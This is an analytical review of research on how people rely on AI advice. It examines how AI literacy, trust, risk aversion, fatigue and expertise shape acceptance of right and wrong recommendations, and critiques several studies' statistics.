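Some researchers count using AI as part of understanding it, while others treat use as a result of understanding. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, include having used AI in their measure of a person's background in AI. In one of the studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), frequency of use is the outcome, and people who scored lower on a test of AI knowledge reported using AI more often. If knowledge and use really do go in opposite directions, combining them into one score could hide the effects of both.

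### How to test for moderation

To test whether understanding moderates the effect of trust, researchers add the product of the two to their equation:

reliance = a + b × trust + c × understanding + d × (trust × understanding)

Suppose researchers measure trust and understanding in standard deviations from the average, so an average person scores 0 on both. One more standard deviation of trust then changes reliance by b + d × understanding. If b is 0.40 and d is −0.15, the effect of trust is 0.40 when understanding is average, 0.55 when it is one standard deviation below average, and 0.25 when it is one standard deviation above.

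The coefficient c is the direct effect of understanding on reliance, not a moderating effect. The table shows predicted reliance, relative to the average person, if c is −0.20. Low and high mean one standard deviation below and above average.

| | Low trust | High trust | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect only (d = 0), low understanding | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Direct effect only (d = 0), high understanding | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
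| With moderation (d = −0.15), low understanding | −0.35 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| With moderation (d = −0.15), high understanding | −0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

In the first two rows, people who understand AI rely on it less, but trust affects their reliance as much as it affects everyone else's. Understanding AI changes the effect of trust only in the last two rows.

Moderation is also harder to detect. If trust and understanding are uncorrelated, a study needs about seven times as many participants to detect a d of −0.15 as reliably as a b of 0.40, because the number needed grows with the square of the ratio of b to d.

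A clear negative d would mean that trusting people follow less advice if they understand AI. Some of the advice they stop following could be right, so this result would not show that understanding helps. To find out whether understanding makes people better at choosing which advice to follow, researchers have to compare its effects on right and wrong advice.

### Who wants to use AI?

Most people expect those who know more about AI to want it more. In four polls by Tully and colleagues, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted this. All 36 executives surveyed at an insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers with more AI knowledge.

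Seven studies by Tully and colleagues found the opposite in most cases. In one, 234 students took a 25-question test on AI and rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submit its text unchanged). Ratings were 0.05 points lower for each additional correct answer, so students who got 22 questions right averaged about half a point less than those who got 12 right.

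The researchers also compared 27 countries. A country with twice the AI talent score of another scored about six points lower on a 100-point scale of enthusiasm for AI, or about four points lower after adjusting for human development. But the talent score is based on measures such as AI job titles and programming activity, so it reflects specialists' skills more than ordinary citizens' knowledge.

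Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to a sense of magic. Someone who doesn't know how a chatbot writes a love poem may be more amazed that it can, and so more eager to use it. In a study of 1,000 people, those who scored lower on knowledge of AI found it more magical and felt more awe, although they also thought it less capable and feared it more. The pattern reversed for tasks that don't seem to require human qualities such as emotions or a sense of humour, where people who knew more about AI had the stronger preference for it.

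Careless answers could produce some of these results. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed the study of past use, in which 401 people said how often they had used five kinds of AI tool. Tested knowledge was only weakly related to the use of writing assistants such as ChatGPT, and the link's statistical significance depended on which other variables the analysis adjusted for. Knowledge was strongly related to the use of the other four kinds, such as image generators and health apps. The predicted share of people who had never used a given one of these four rose from 50% among those with very low knowledge scores to 82% among those with very high scores.

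Between 65% and 78% of respondents had never used each of those four kinds of tool. Someone who picks one of the five answers at random has an 80% chance of claiming to have used such a tool, and will also do badly on a knowledge test. Random answers would distort the results for writing assistants much less, because about two-thirds of respondents had used one. Inouzhe Valdes does not raise this possibility. Random answers can't explain all the results, because among the students, the link remained when Tully and colleagues excluded those who had failed an attention check.

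These studies also did not give people recommendations to accept or reject, so they are evidence about who uses AI, not about who follows its advice.

### A little knowledge

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people use advice by asking about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants judged ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then got a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

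The researchers scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1. Familiarity with AI, such as having read about it in the news, counted for 40% of the score, experience of programming or using AI for another 40%, and two quiz questions for the remaining 20%. Only 25 people answered both questions correctly.

In Horowitz and Kahn's model, people with no background in AI switched answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with an intermediate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the *Dunning–Kruger effect*, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. On this account, complete beginners are wary of AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and experts know when to question it.

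The fall in switching at the highest background scores is less certain than it looks. The 16% appears to be the model's prediction for a score of 1, but nobody scored above about 0.9. At 0.9, the published coefficients give about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, and three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so for most people more background went with slightly more switching. In the raw averages, however, the peak was at a lower score, near the average.

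Among people who did badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background increased. This suggests that background helped them choose which advice to follow, but people with more background may also have differed in education or ability.

### Cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, where all students learn about AI. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets' average background score was 0.41, and the civilians' was 0.25.

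On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. About half of the advice was wrong, so cadets followed about 8% of the wrong advice and civilians about 18%. Yet the two groups had about the same general trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1).

The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested their adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of cases when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when they read that testing was unfinished. The civilians switched about equally often either way.

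The background score did not predict who followed wrong advice once Kahn and colleagues accounted for which group people belonged to, so the cadets' AI education may not explain the gap between them and the civilians. The cadets also differed from the civilians in many other ways. They had done much better at the task during practice (77% correct, compared with 52%), had military training, and took part in 2025, three years after the civilians and after the release of ChatGPT. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

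Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of trials. These can't all be rejections, because only about half of the advice was correct. People would have had to reject about 90% of the correct advice, although many must already have had the right answer. The count therefore seems to include people who agreed with the AI from the start and had nothing to change. If so, the result doesn't show whether cadets were as reluctant as civilians to accept a correction.

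### Overrating oneself

People also need to judge their own ability. *Knowing about Knowing* (2023), by Gaole He, Lucie Kuiper and Ujwal Gadiraju, argues that an illusion of competence can keep people from relying on AI appropriately. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on AI and the Dunning–Kruger effect, cites it among other research on self-assessment.

In the tax example, the woman should follow the chatbot when they disagree, because she is right 60% of the time and it is right 80%. But if she thinks she is right 90% of the time, then by Bayes' rule she will conclude that the chatbot has only a 31% chance of being right when they disagree. She then keeps her own answer every time and gets 60% of the questions right instead of 80%.

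Overconfidence can also lead people to over-rely on a chatbot if they overestimate their ability to check its answers. Someone who is sure she would notice a mistake may read an answer quickly, find nothing wrong and accept it. Researchers can't tell which kind of overconfidence someone has by asking only how much she knows about AI.

Using AI may change how well people judge their own performance. According to *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a review, Fernandes and colleagues found that AI tools can reduce people's overconfidence but sometimes make their self-assessments less precise. Both can happen at once. Suppose three people get 8, 12 and 16 questions right without AI and guess that they got 11, 15 and 19. All three are overconfident, but those who scored higher also guessed higher. With AI they get 10, 13 and 16 right, and each guesses 13. They are no longer overconfident on average,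 but you can't tell from their guesses who did best.

If using AI makes it harder for people to tell their strong answers from their weak ones, they will also find it harder to know when to overrule the AI.

### Knowing the subject

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They conclude that professional experience and knowledge of the subject are the best protection against following wrong advice. Two of the studies they describe measured how wrong automated suggestions affected doctors' accuracy.

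| Doctors | Accuracy otherwise | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists reading mammograms, inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Radiologists reading mammograms, moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Radiologists reading mammograms, very experienced | 82% | 46% |
| Doctors reading heart traces, not training in cardiology | 86% | 27% |
| Doctors reading heart traces, training in cardiology | 85% | 42% |

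The experts resisted wrong suggestions more often, but their accuracy still fell by about half. The studies were small, with 27 radiologists and 30 doctors.

Romeo and Conti also conclude that AI literacy enables people to rely on AI appropriately, but they cite only two studies for this. One is the aircraft experiment by Horowitz and Kahn. The other tested a warning about possible errors, which is much narrower than AI literacy. Their review also left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their research on this subject.

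*Guided By AI* (Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley, 2024) cites a study in which people familiar with a task reported more trust in an AI but followed its suggestions less, perhaps because they could see that the AI was good but didn't need it. The paper also cites a study in which people with low AI literacy were more likely to choose medical treatments that matched an AI's suggestion.

### A chatbot called David

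Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested whether subject knowledge changes the effect of a human-like design. They had 1,256 people ask a chatbot for investment advice. The chatbot had either a man's photograph or a picture of a computer, either the name David or a code, and either a friendly or a machine-like style. Participants then rated how human it seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation. They also rated their own knowledge of finance from 1 to 7.

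People who found the chatbot more human-like trusted its competence more, especially if they thought they knew little about finance. The published equation has the same form as the one for moderation:

effect of human-likeness on trust = 0.303 − 0.023 × financial knowledge

Each additional point of human-likeness was associated with about 0.25 more points of trust for people who rated their knowledge at 2.3, one standard deviation below average, and about 0.17 more for those at 5.6, one standard deviation above. This moderation by knowledge is statistically significant but small. Adding it to the model raised the share of variation in trust explained from 16.3% to 16.8%.

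People who had more trust in the chatbot's competence perceived less risk. Each additional point of human-likeness was associated, through this trust, with perceived risk that was 0.093 points lower among people with low financial knowledge and 0.060 points lower among those with high knowledge. The paper's abstract describes this indirect effect as positive for knowledgeable people, but in the results it was negative for both groups and weaker for the knowledgeable one.

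The randomly assigned designs had a small effect on how human the chatbot seemed and no detectable effect on trust, so the random assignment doesn't establish that a human-like design makes people trust a chatbot more. Participants who rated the chatbot as more human also reported more trust, but they gave both ratings after the conversation, so people who already trusted the chatbot may have described it as more human.

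Reani and colleagues asked participants to rate their own knowledge of finance, not of AI, and these ratings may partly reflect confidence. Participants also did not decide whether to invest. The experiment is therefore evidence about how trust forms, but not about whether understanding weakens the link between trust and reliance.

### What happens when people learn more

Most of these findings are correlations, so education, ability or interest in technology could explain them. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people may learn about AI by using it a lot. To find out how understanding AI affects reliance, researchers have to teach some people about it and not others.

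The few experimental results are mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI-literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which a short AI-literacy intervention did not reduce over-reliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. These results may not conflict, because students can learn to question a chatbot more without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

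Romeo and Conti describe several related experiments. In a study of 93 people choosing job candidates, those warned about possible AI errors checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly, and more thorough checking was associated with better decisions. Giving 40 students knowledge about lending made them rely less on an AI's wrong predictions about loans. But giving 92 radiologists favourable or unfavourable information about AI did not significantly change their diagnoses. Specific knowledge that people can use to check an answer may therefore help more than a general message about AI, though these studies are too small and too different to establish this.

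A lesson about AI that reduces over-reliance can also make decisions worse. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 questions, and the AI is right on 90. Before the lesson, she accepts 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. The lesson makes her more sceptical, and both rates fall by 10 percentage points, so she accepts nine fewer right answers and one fewer wrong answer.

| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
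|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72 of 90 | 63 of 90 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Correct decisions | 77 | 69 |

An experimenter who tested her only with wrong advice would call the lesson a success, although it led her to get eight decisions wrong that she would otherwise have gotten right. Researchers therefore have to test training with both right and wrong advice, in realistic proportions.

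### Does understanding change the effect of trust, risk propensity or fatigue?

The best available data on trust come from Horowitz and Kahn, who measured people's trust in AI and their background in it. They describe an interaction between the two, but their published models don't include the product of trust and background, which would test for one. The models instead include the square of background, which tests whether the effect of background follows a curve. The effect of trust is also unclear. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with more favourable attitudes to AI rely on it more, but the coefficient for attitudes in these models is slightly negative (−0.27).

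The idea that understanding AI weakens the effect of trust is still little more than a reasonable guess. The same data, from about 9,000 participants, might be enough to detect this moderation if someone added the missing interaction term between understanding and trust and analysed right and wrong advice separately.

None of these studies tests the role of risk propensity. Understanding AI might matter more to people who dislike unknown odds than to people who dislike risk in general. Someone with ambiguity aversion has less reason to ignore a chatbot once she learns that it gets 80% of tax questions right, because she now knows the odds. But if the chatbot recommends shares, knowing how it works won't make someone who dislikes risk more willing to risk her savings. To test this, experimenters could measure both attitudes beforehand and tell only some participants how accurate the AI is.

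The experiments on sleep loss and time pressure did not compare people with different levels of AI understanding, so they do not show whether understanding helps people when they are tired. Knowing that chatbots invent facts helps only if a person makes the effort to check, so tiredness could cancel the benefit. But understanding could still protect tired people if it has become a simple habit, such as never moving money before reading the fund's own documents. A proper test would compare tired and rested people after giving a randomly chosen half of each group a lesson on AI.

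## How do trust, risk attitude and fatigue act together?

No published study seems to have measured trust, risk propensity, decision fatigue and AI understanding together and tested their combined effect on reliance. Several surveys measured some of these factors together, but they can't establish cause and effect. In experiments that measured several personal traits at once, most traits predicted little. People's knowledge of the subject and their opinion of the AI were usually better predictors. Nobody has found a reliable interaction between trust and time pressure.

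### The combined account

In one account, risk propensity and trust affect how tired people become, fatigue affects how much they rely on AI, and understanding of AI strengthens or weakens these links. For example, if the woman with the savings trusts the chatbot, she may check less of what it tells her and be less tired by the evening. If she dislikes risk, she may wear herself out comparing funds for hours, then accept the next recommendation without reading it properly.

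In this account, fatigue is a mediator. Suppose researchers measure everything in standard deviations. One more standard deviation of trust changes fatigue by −0.30, and one more of fatigue changes reliance by 0.20. The *indirect effect* of trust through fatigue is the product of the two:

indirect effect = −0.30 × 0.20 = −0.06

Trust would probably also affect reliance directly. If that direct effect is 0.40, the total effect is 0.40 − 0.06 = 0.34. People who trust AI more would still rely on it more, but slightly less than if trust didn't also reduce their fatigue. Understanding of AI could change how much trust reduces fatigue or how much fatigue raises reliance. If fatigue raised reliance by only 0.10 among people who understand AI well, the indirect effect for them would be −0.03.

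The numbers are invented, and both links are doubtful. Sleep-deprived people gave more weight to human advice but checked an automated aid more thoroughly, so fatigue might not increase reliance on AI. No one seems to have tested experimentally whether trusting an AI makes people less tired.

### Surveys that cover parts of the account

*Risk perception and generative AI discontinuance intention* (Zhao and Liu, 2026) comes closest to testing fatigue as a mediator. It surveyed 426 users of generative AI, about four-fifths of them aged 25 or younger. People who saw more risk of misinformation in AI reported more fatigue from dealing with it (coefficient 0.469), and those with more of this fatigue were more anxious about AI (0.196). The indirect effect through fatigue was 0.092, or 38% of the total association between perceived risk and anxiety.

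More anxious people were also slightly more likely to intend to stop using AI (coefficient 0.195). Multiplying all three coefficients gives 0.018, so the chain from perceived risk to intending to stop is very weak. It also conflicts with the combined account, in which tired people rely on AI more.

Zhao and Liu measured perceived risk rather than risk propensity, and did not measure trust. Their questions about risk and fatigue also overlap. One statement about fatigue was "I'm tired of constantly evaluating whether AI-generated information is trustworthy." Someone who sees no risk of misinformation has little reason to agree with that, however tired she is, so the wording creates part of the link between perceived risk and fatigue.

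*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) surveyed 342 people in South Korea about an AI system of their choice. People who trusted the system more scored higher on "trust calibration" (0.631), and those who scored higher on calibration reported relying on the system more (0.600), giving an indirect effect of trust on reliance of 0.38. Calibration normally means that people's trust matches how well a system performs, but Rehman asked people whether they thought their trust matched. Someone who trusts a bad chatbot completely would probably say yes. Rehman acknowledges that the survey can't show whether anyone's reliance was appropriate.

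In the same survey, people who thought their AI system explained itself well also felt they understood it better, and this link was stronger among people with higher AI literacy. The coefficient was 0.349 at average literacy, about 0.54 at one standard deviation above average and about 0.16 at one standard deviation below. Rehman did not test whether literacy also changes the link between trust and reliance.

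*Perceived AI Consumer-Driven Decision Integrity* (Khan and Shehawy, 2025) included both familiarity with AI and decision fatigue in a survey of 828 shoppers in Saudi Arabia. It combined fatigue with cognitive load in a single three-item scale, so the two can't be separated. The outcome was how much integrity shoppers saw in AI decisions, not whether they followed them.

Khan and Shehawy report a direct effect of load and fatigue of 0.097, which equals the sum of their two indirect effects (0.051 + 0.046). Their other four direct effects match their indirect effects in the same way. The model therefore seems to have had no separate direct paths. If so, Khan and Shehawy assumed that fatigue works entirely through the mediators and did not test whether it does.

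Among the healthcare workers surveyed by Shamszare and Choudhury, those who thought AI reduced their workload trusted it more and were more favourable to using it in decisions. Of the surveys of professionals, this one comes closest to covering trust, risk attitude and fatigue together because it also asked about perceived risk, although believing that AI saves work is different from being tired.

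Shalu et al. asked 500 adults in and around Delhi about both trust in AI and decision fatigue, but report only correlations between pairs of variables. They report a correlation of 0.81 between attitudes to AI and frequency of use, with a p-value of 0.053. Among 500 people, a correlation that strong would have a p-value far below 0.001. The reported p-value is about what you would get from six data points, so the survey is of little use as evidence.

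### Why a one-time survey can't confirm the chain

Suppose a survey finds a correlation of −0.30 between trust and fatigue, 0.20 between fatigue and reliance, and −0.06 between trust and reliance. These correlations would arise if trust affected fatigue, fatigue affected reliance, and trust had no direct effect on reliance, but other causal orders would produce the same correlations.

| Causal order | What might be happening |
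|---|---|
| Trust → fatigue → reliance | Trusting people check less and stay fresher, and tired people accept more advice |
| Reliance → fatigue → trust | People who rely on AI a lot get tired from supervising it, and tired people trust it less |
| Fatigue → trust, and fatigue → reliance | Tired people lose patience with AI but accept its advice to save effort |

Researchers can't tell which order is right by analyzing these correlations, so they have to assume one, and their assumptions sometimes differ. Zhang and colleagues treat risk propensity as a mediator through which past experience shapes trust in AI, whereas the combined account starts from risk propensity.

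Omitting a trait from the analysis can also produce an apparent indirect effect where none exists. Suppose trust, fatigue and reliance don't affect one another, but calm people are more trusting (a correlation of 0.6), less tired (−0.5) and less inclined to rely on advice (−0.4). Trust and fatigue will then correlate at −0.30 (0.6 × −0.5), and fatigue and reliance at 0.20 (−0.5 × −0.4). A mediation analysis that leaves out calmness will give an indirect effect of trust on reliance, through fatigue, of about −0.04. In a survey of 500 people, that effect would probably be statistically significant.

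Each respondent also answers all the questions, so habits such as agreeing with most statements can make the answers correlate. If such habits account for 10% of the variation in each of two scales, they create a correlation of 0.10 between them, which is larger than many of the indirect effects in these surveys.

Randomly assigning only the first variable in a causal chain doesn't show how the later ones affect each other. Reani and colleagues randomly assigned people to a more or less human-like chatbot, but measured trust and perceived risk without manipulating either, so either one could have influenced the other.

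### An experiment that would test it

Researchers could begin by testing each link separately. To test whether trust affects fatigue, they could randomly assign people to see an AI's successes or its failures during practice rounds, have everyone make 100 decisions with that AI, and measure how tired they are. To test whether fatigue affects reliance, they could assign other people to tiring or easy work before giving them AI advice.

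Even if both experiments succeeded, the chain might not exist. Suppose trust lowers fatigue by 0.60 in half of people and has no effect on the rest, while fatigue raises reliance by 0.40 only in the other half. The average effects are −0.30 and 0.20, and their product is −0.06. Yet trust doesn't affect anyone's reliance through fatigue, because nobody has both effects.

A better experiment would randomly vary trust and interrupt the chain by giving half of the participants enough rest to keep them from tiring. With the invented numbers from before, one standard deviation of trust would raise reliance by 0.34 without the rest and by 0.40 with it.

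Researchers would need about 35,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, assuming they shift trust by a full standard deviation and measure each person's reliance once. More measurements per person would reduce the number, but an indirect effect this small would hardly affect anyone's decisions. The chain is worth testing only if its links are much stronger than in the example.

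Researchers can't assign risk propensity at random. They could measure it beforehand, along with how well people understand AI, and see whether the experimental effects differ between cautious and bold people. But any such difference could come from something else that distinguishes the two groups.

### People who leave decisions to others

Other studies leave out fatigue but measure several traits in the same people, which helps show what traits matter. Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, studied *buckpassing*, the habit of leaving decisions to others. They asked 810 unpaid volunteers from 69 countries to judge whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. The volunteers could answer immediately or first open ChatGPT's answer, which the researchers had arranged to be wrong for four of the ten statements.

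Volunteers with low buckpassing scores opened the AI's answer 25% of the time, and those with high scores 33%. Part of this gap seems to come from other differences between the two groups. When Mei and colleagues adjusted for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI, the coefficient for buckpassing fell from 0.062 to 0.048 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The table shows what the adjusted coefficients mean for the odds of opening the answer.

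| Difference between people | Change in the odds |
|---|---|
| Graduate education rather than high school or less | +87% |
| Average rather than above-average knowledge of nutrition | +81% |
| Below-average rather than above-average knowledge of nutrition | +65% |
| High opinion of AI's accuracy | +29% |
| One standard deviation more buckpassing | +16% |
| Ten years older | −14% |

People with higher buckpassing scores also said they had relied on the AI more, and they spent slightly less time on its explanations. Both links remained after the same adjustments. But reliance was measured with a single self-rating, and the difference in time was only 0.4 seconds per point on a 12-point scale, compared with an average of 14 seconds.

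Together, these factors explained only about 3% of the variation in who opened the answer. The share rose to 47% when the model gave each person and each statement a separate baseline. Some people therefore seem to consult AI much more readily than others, for reasons the questionnaire mostly did not measure.

Opening the AI's answer shows that a volunteer sought advice, but not that they followed it. When the AI was wrong, volunteers got 23% of the statements right if they had opened its answer and 57% if they hadn't. Some of that gap may be because people opened the answer when they were unsure and would have done badly anyway.

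### Dermatologists

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) tested 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. The doctors judged whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant, saw advice from a simulated AI, and could then revise their answers. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer only 10% of the time. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%. Accepting every recommendation would have raised it to 79%.

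Doctors who trusted the AI more gave its advice more weight. Doctors who were more inclined to trust technology in general also gave the advice more weight, apparently because they trusted this system more. More experienced doctors trusted the AI less and relied on it less. Interest in technology, confidence in handling it and enjoyment of hard thinking had no detectable effect.

The effects were small. Scoring one point higher on a five-point scale of propensity to trust technology was associated, through trust, with a weight of advice only 0.024 higher. Küper and colleagues report that trust explained 24% of the variation in relative AI reliance, but their test statistic implies about 6%. They appear to have reported the correlation, 0.24, without squaring it.

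It is unclear which factors would still matter once the others were taken into account. Küper and colleagues planned to put them all in one model, but it fitted the data badly, so they tested each factor separately. They also asked about trust only after the task, which may have influenced the ratings.

### Risk aversion, trust and mindfulness

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, 302 online workers judged hotel reviews with AI advice that was wrong half the time. Risk-averse people were less likely to accept advice that would have corrected them, whether risk aversion was measured by a personality questionnaire (−0.33) or by lottery choices (−0.39). They were no better or worse at rejecting wrong advice. This is some evidence that risk-averse people under-rely on AI, and the imprecise estimate from Kornowicz and Thommes is in the same direction.

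These results call for caution, partly because the two measures of risk aversion disagreed. The questionnaire classed 35% of participants as risk-averse, while the lotteries classed 70% that way. The trust result is also puzzling. People who trusted the AI more were less likely to accept its right advice (−0.89) and more likely to reject its wrong advice (0.74), the opposite of what happened with the dermatologists. The trust scale may have run in the other direction from the one described, which could explain this. Neither risk aversion nor trust reliably predicted accuracy.

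Xavier, Hughes and Korunka (2026), in *Mindfulness, creative self-efficacy, and communal-agentic orientation in human–AI decision-making*, studied how 549 UK professionals allocated a budget before and after AI input. About 28% revised their first decision. The study found no detectable link between revision and either mindfulness (attending to the present moment without judging it) or creative self-efficacy (belief in one's ability to produce creative ideas).

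Mindfulness and creative confidence interacted (p = 0.034). More mindful people seemed more likely to revise if they had little creative confidence and less likely if they had a lot, but neither trend was significant on its own. The evidence is weak, especially as Xavier and colleagues tested several interactions. They also counted any revision, even one away from the AI's recommendation. The result is harder still to interpret because the published fit statistics look like those of a model with three outcomes (raised, lowered and unchanged), not the two that the article describes.

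### Professionals and online volunteers

The dermatologists changed their minds less often than the online participants in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment who saw no highlighted words. They rejected more of the wrong advice (their relative self-reliance was 86%, compared with 72%), but they also rejected nearly all the advice that would have helped them (their relative AI reliance was 10%, compared with 30%).

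Küper and colleagues make a similar comparison with an earlier experiment by Küper and Krämer, in which laypeople assigned works of art to periods. The laypeople relied on the AI more than the doctors did, and their interest in technology and confidence with it mattered, as did their propensity to trust it. Doctors may judge advice by their experience of the field, while people who know little about a subject have only their feelings about technology to guide them. But skin cancer and art history also differ in difficulty and stakes, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

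The scoring may also exaggerate the doctors' stubbornness. They answered on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), and the researchers counted anything from 41 to 60 as wrong. If a lesion was malignant and the AI's advice was 83, a doctor who moved from 30 to 55 still counted as wrong, although she had moved almost halfway to the AI's number. But the average weight of advice was only about 0.1, so most doctors moved very little.

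Professionals differ in how they respond to AI advice. Campagner et al. (2026) analysed about 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies and found up to 81% alignment with the AI, but differing degrees of appropriate reliance. Experience doesn't always reduce trust in AI. Shamszare and Choudhury found that clinical experience had no effect, though few of their respondents had used AI.

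### Does trust matter more under pressure?

In their time-limit experiment, Shaw and Nave tested whether trust matters more under time pressure and found no statistically reliable interaction between the two. Trust could matter more under pressure because a trusting person might check an AI's answer when she has plenty of time but accept it when she has 30 seconds left, while a distrustful person would stay with her own answer.

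Their result doesn't rule out an interaction, since interactions are hard to detect. Whether one appears also depends on how researchers measure the effect of trust. Suppose trusting people follow 60% of wrong advice and distrustful people 40% when they have time, but 90% and 80% when they are hurried. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 10, but trust multiplies the odds of following wrong advice by 2.25 in both cases. An analysis of percentages would therefore find an interaction that an analysis of odds would not.

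The hotel-review experiment with the 302 online workers also included a 30-second limit. Its researchers predicted that trust and risk aversion would influence how people responded to time pressure, but their main results link these traits only to overall reliance. The effect of the deadline varied with the kind of explanation. When ChatGPT had written a justification for each recommendation, hurried participants became worse at both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. They took 20 seconds on average, so they rushed more than the limit required.

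Confidence is another plausible moderator, since trust in an AI might matter most to people who doubt their own answer. Küper and colleagues found no sign of this among the dermatologists (p = 0.88), but their measure of confidence was rough. They inferred it from how close a doctor's first answer was to either end of the scale.

Nobody seems to have tested whether fatigue interacts with trust or with risk propensity. An interaction with risk propensity is plausible because accepting advice unchecked saves effort but risks error. A rested person may check the advice whether or not she likes risk, but checking takes more effort when she is tired, so her willingness to take risks could then decide whether she checks. Researchers could test this by measuring risk propensity, assigning people to tiring or easy work, and recording how often they check advice before accepting it.

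## What helps people accept good advice and reject bad advice?

In one experiment, some people were paid for accuracy and told after each answer whether it was right. They rejected about twice as much wrong advice as the others and followed slightly more of the right advice. Explanations help when they make advice easier to check, but they may also make people trust an AI that is wrong. Measures that make people think first tend to reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Making people aware that they may over-rely on AI does not seem to be enough.

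A remedy that only makes people more sceptical can do harm, as in the example of the lesson about AI. In the tax example, the chatbot is right in 73% of disagreements, so people who reject one percentage point more of its right answers must also reject 2.7 points more of its wrong ones to break even (73/27). If the chatbot were right in 90% of disagreements, they would have to reject nine points more of its wrong answers.

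### Pay and feedback

Pay gives people a reason to make an effort, and feedback lets them learn how often the AI is wrong, and perhaps on what kind of question. Shaw and Nave tested the two together in their third experiment, where 450 people recruited online solved reasoning puzzles with the unreliable chatbot. About half earned 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right, while the rest got neither the bonuses nor the feedback.

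| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, if they consulted the chatbot | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong answers rejected, if they consulted the chatbot | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy on one puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People rejected good advice less often and also followed bad advice less often. But people with pay and feedback still followed more than half of the wrong answers. Those who used the chatbot at least twice answered correctly 85% of the time when it was right and 41% of the time when it was wrong.

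Much of the improvement may have come from people working harder on the puzzles. Pay and feedback raised accuracy by 22 points on the puzzle people did without the chatbot and by 14 points on the others. Someone who works out the answer herself can see that the chatbot is wrong, whatever she thinks of chatbots. Feedback may also have taught people that the obvious answer was often a trap, which is useful for trick puzzles but less so in ordinary work.

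The experiment can't show whether pay or feedback mattered more, but each seems to reduce over-reliance on its own. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, feedback more than halved the influence of an assistant that was always wrong. In an experiment with 114 people, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*) found that over-reliance fell as the reward for a correct answer rose. Small penalties for errors also made people somewhat more careful in the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. The Jones and Vasconcelos results aren't good evidence about under-reliance, because the assistant in the first experiment never gave right advice and the second mainly measured over-reliance.

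Feedback is often unavailable at work. A loan officer who turns down an applicant on an AI's advice never learns whether that person would have repaid. The woman with the savings may have to wait years to see how her fund does. An employer could create feedback by mixing in old cases with known outcomes, but would have to include enough cases that the AI got wrong. If an AI is 99% accurate, someone who gets feedback on 50 of its answers has a 61% chance of seeing no mistakes. They would learn to trust the AI, which is reasonable, but not how to recognise its rare errors.

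### Raising the stakes

Money can also put people under pressure, especially if they stand to lose it. In *Raising the Stakes*, 85 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with AI advice that was wrong about half the time. Some had fixed pay. For others, each mistake took 80 cents from a possible $2 bonus on half of the reviews and 10 cents from a possible $1 bonus on the rest.

Compared with people on fixed pay, people facing high stakes accepted more of the advice that would correct their mistakes and were not detectably worse at resisting wrong advice. Those facing low stakes, however, resisted wrong advice less often than the fixed-pay group.

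These differences were tiny. The effect size for the high-stakes improvement was 0.023, meaning a random result from the high-stakes condition would be better than a random one from the fixed-pay group about 51% of the time, counting ties as half. An effect that small could hardly be statistically significant with one score for each of 85 people, so the analysis probably treated repeated decisions by the same person as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

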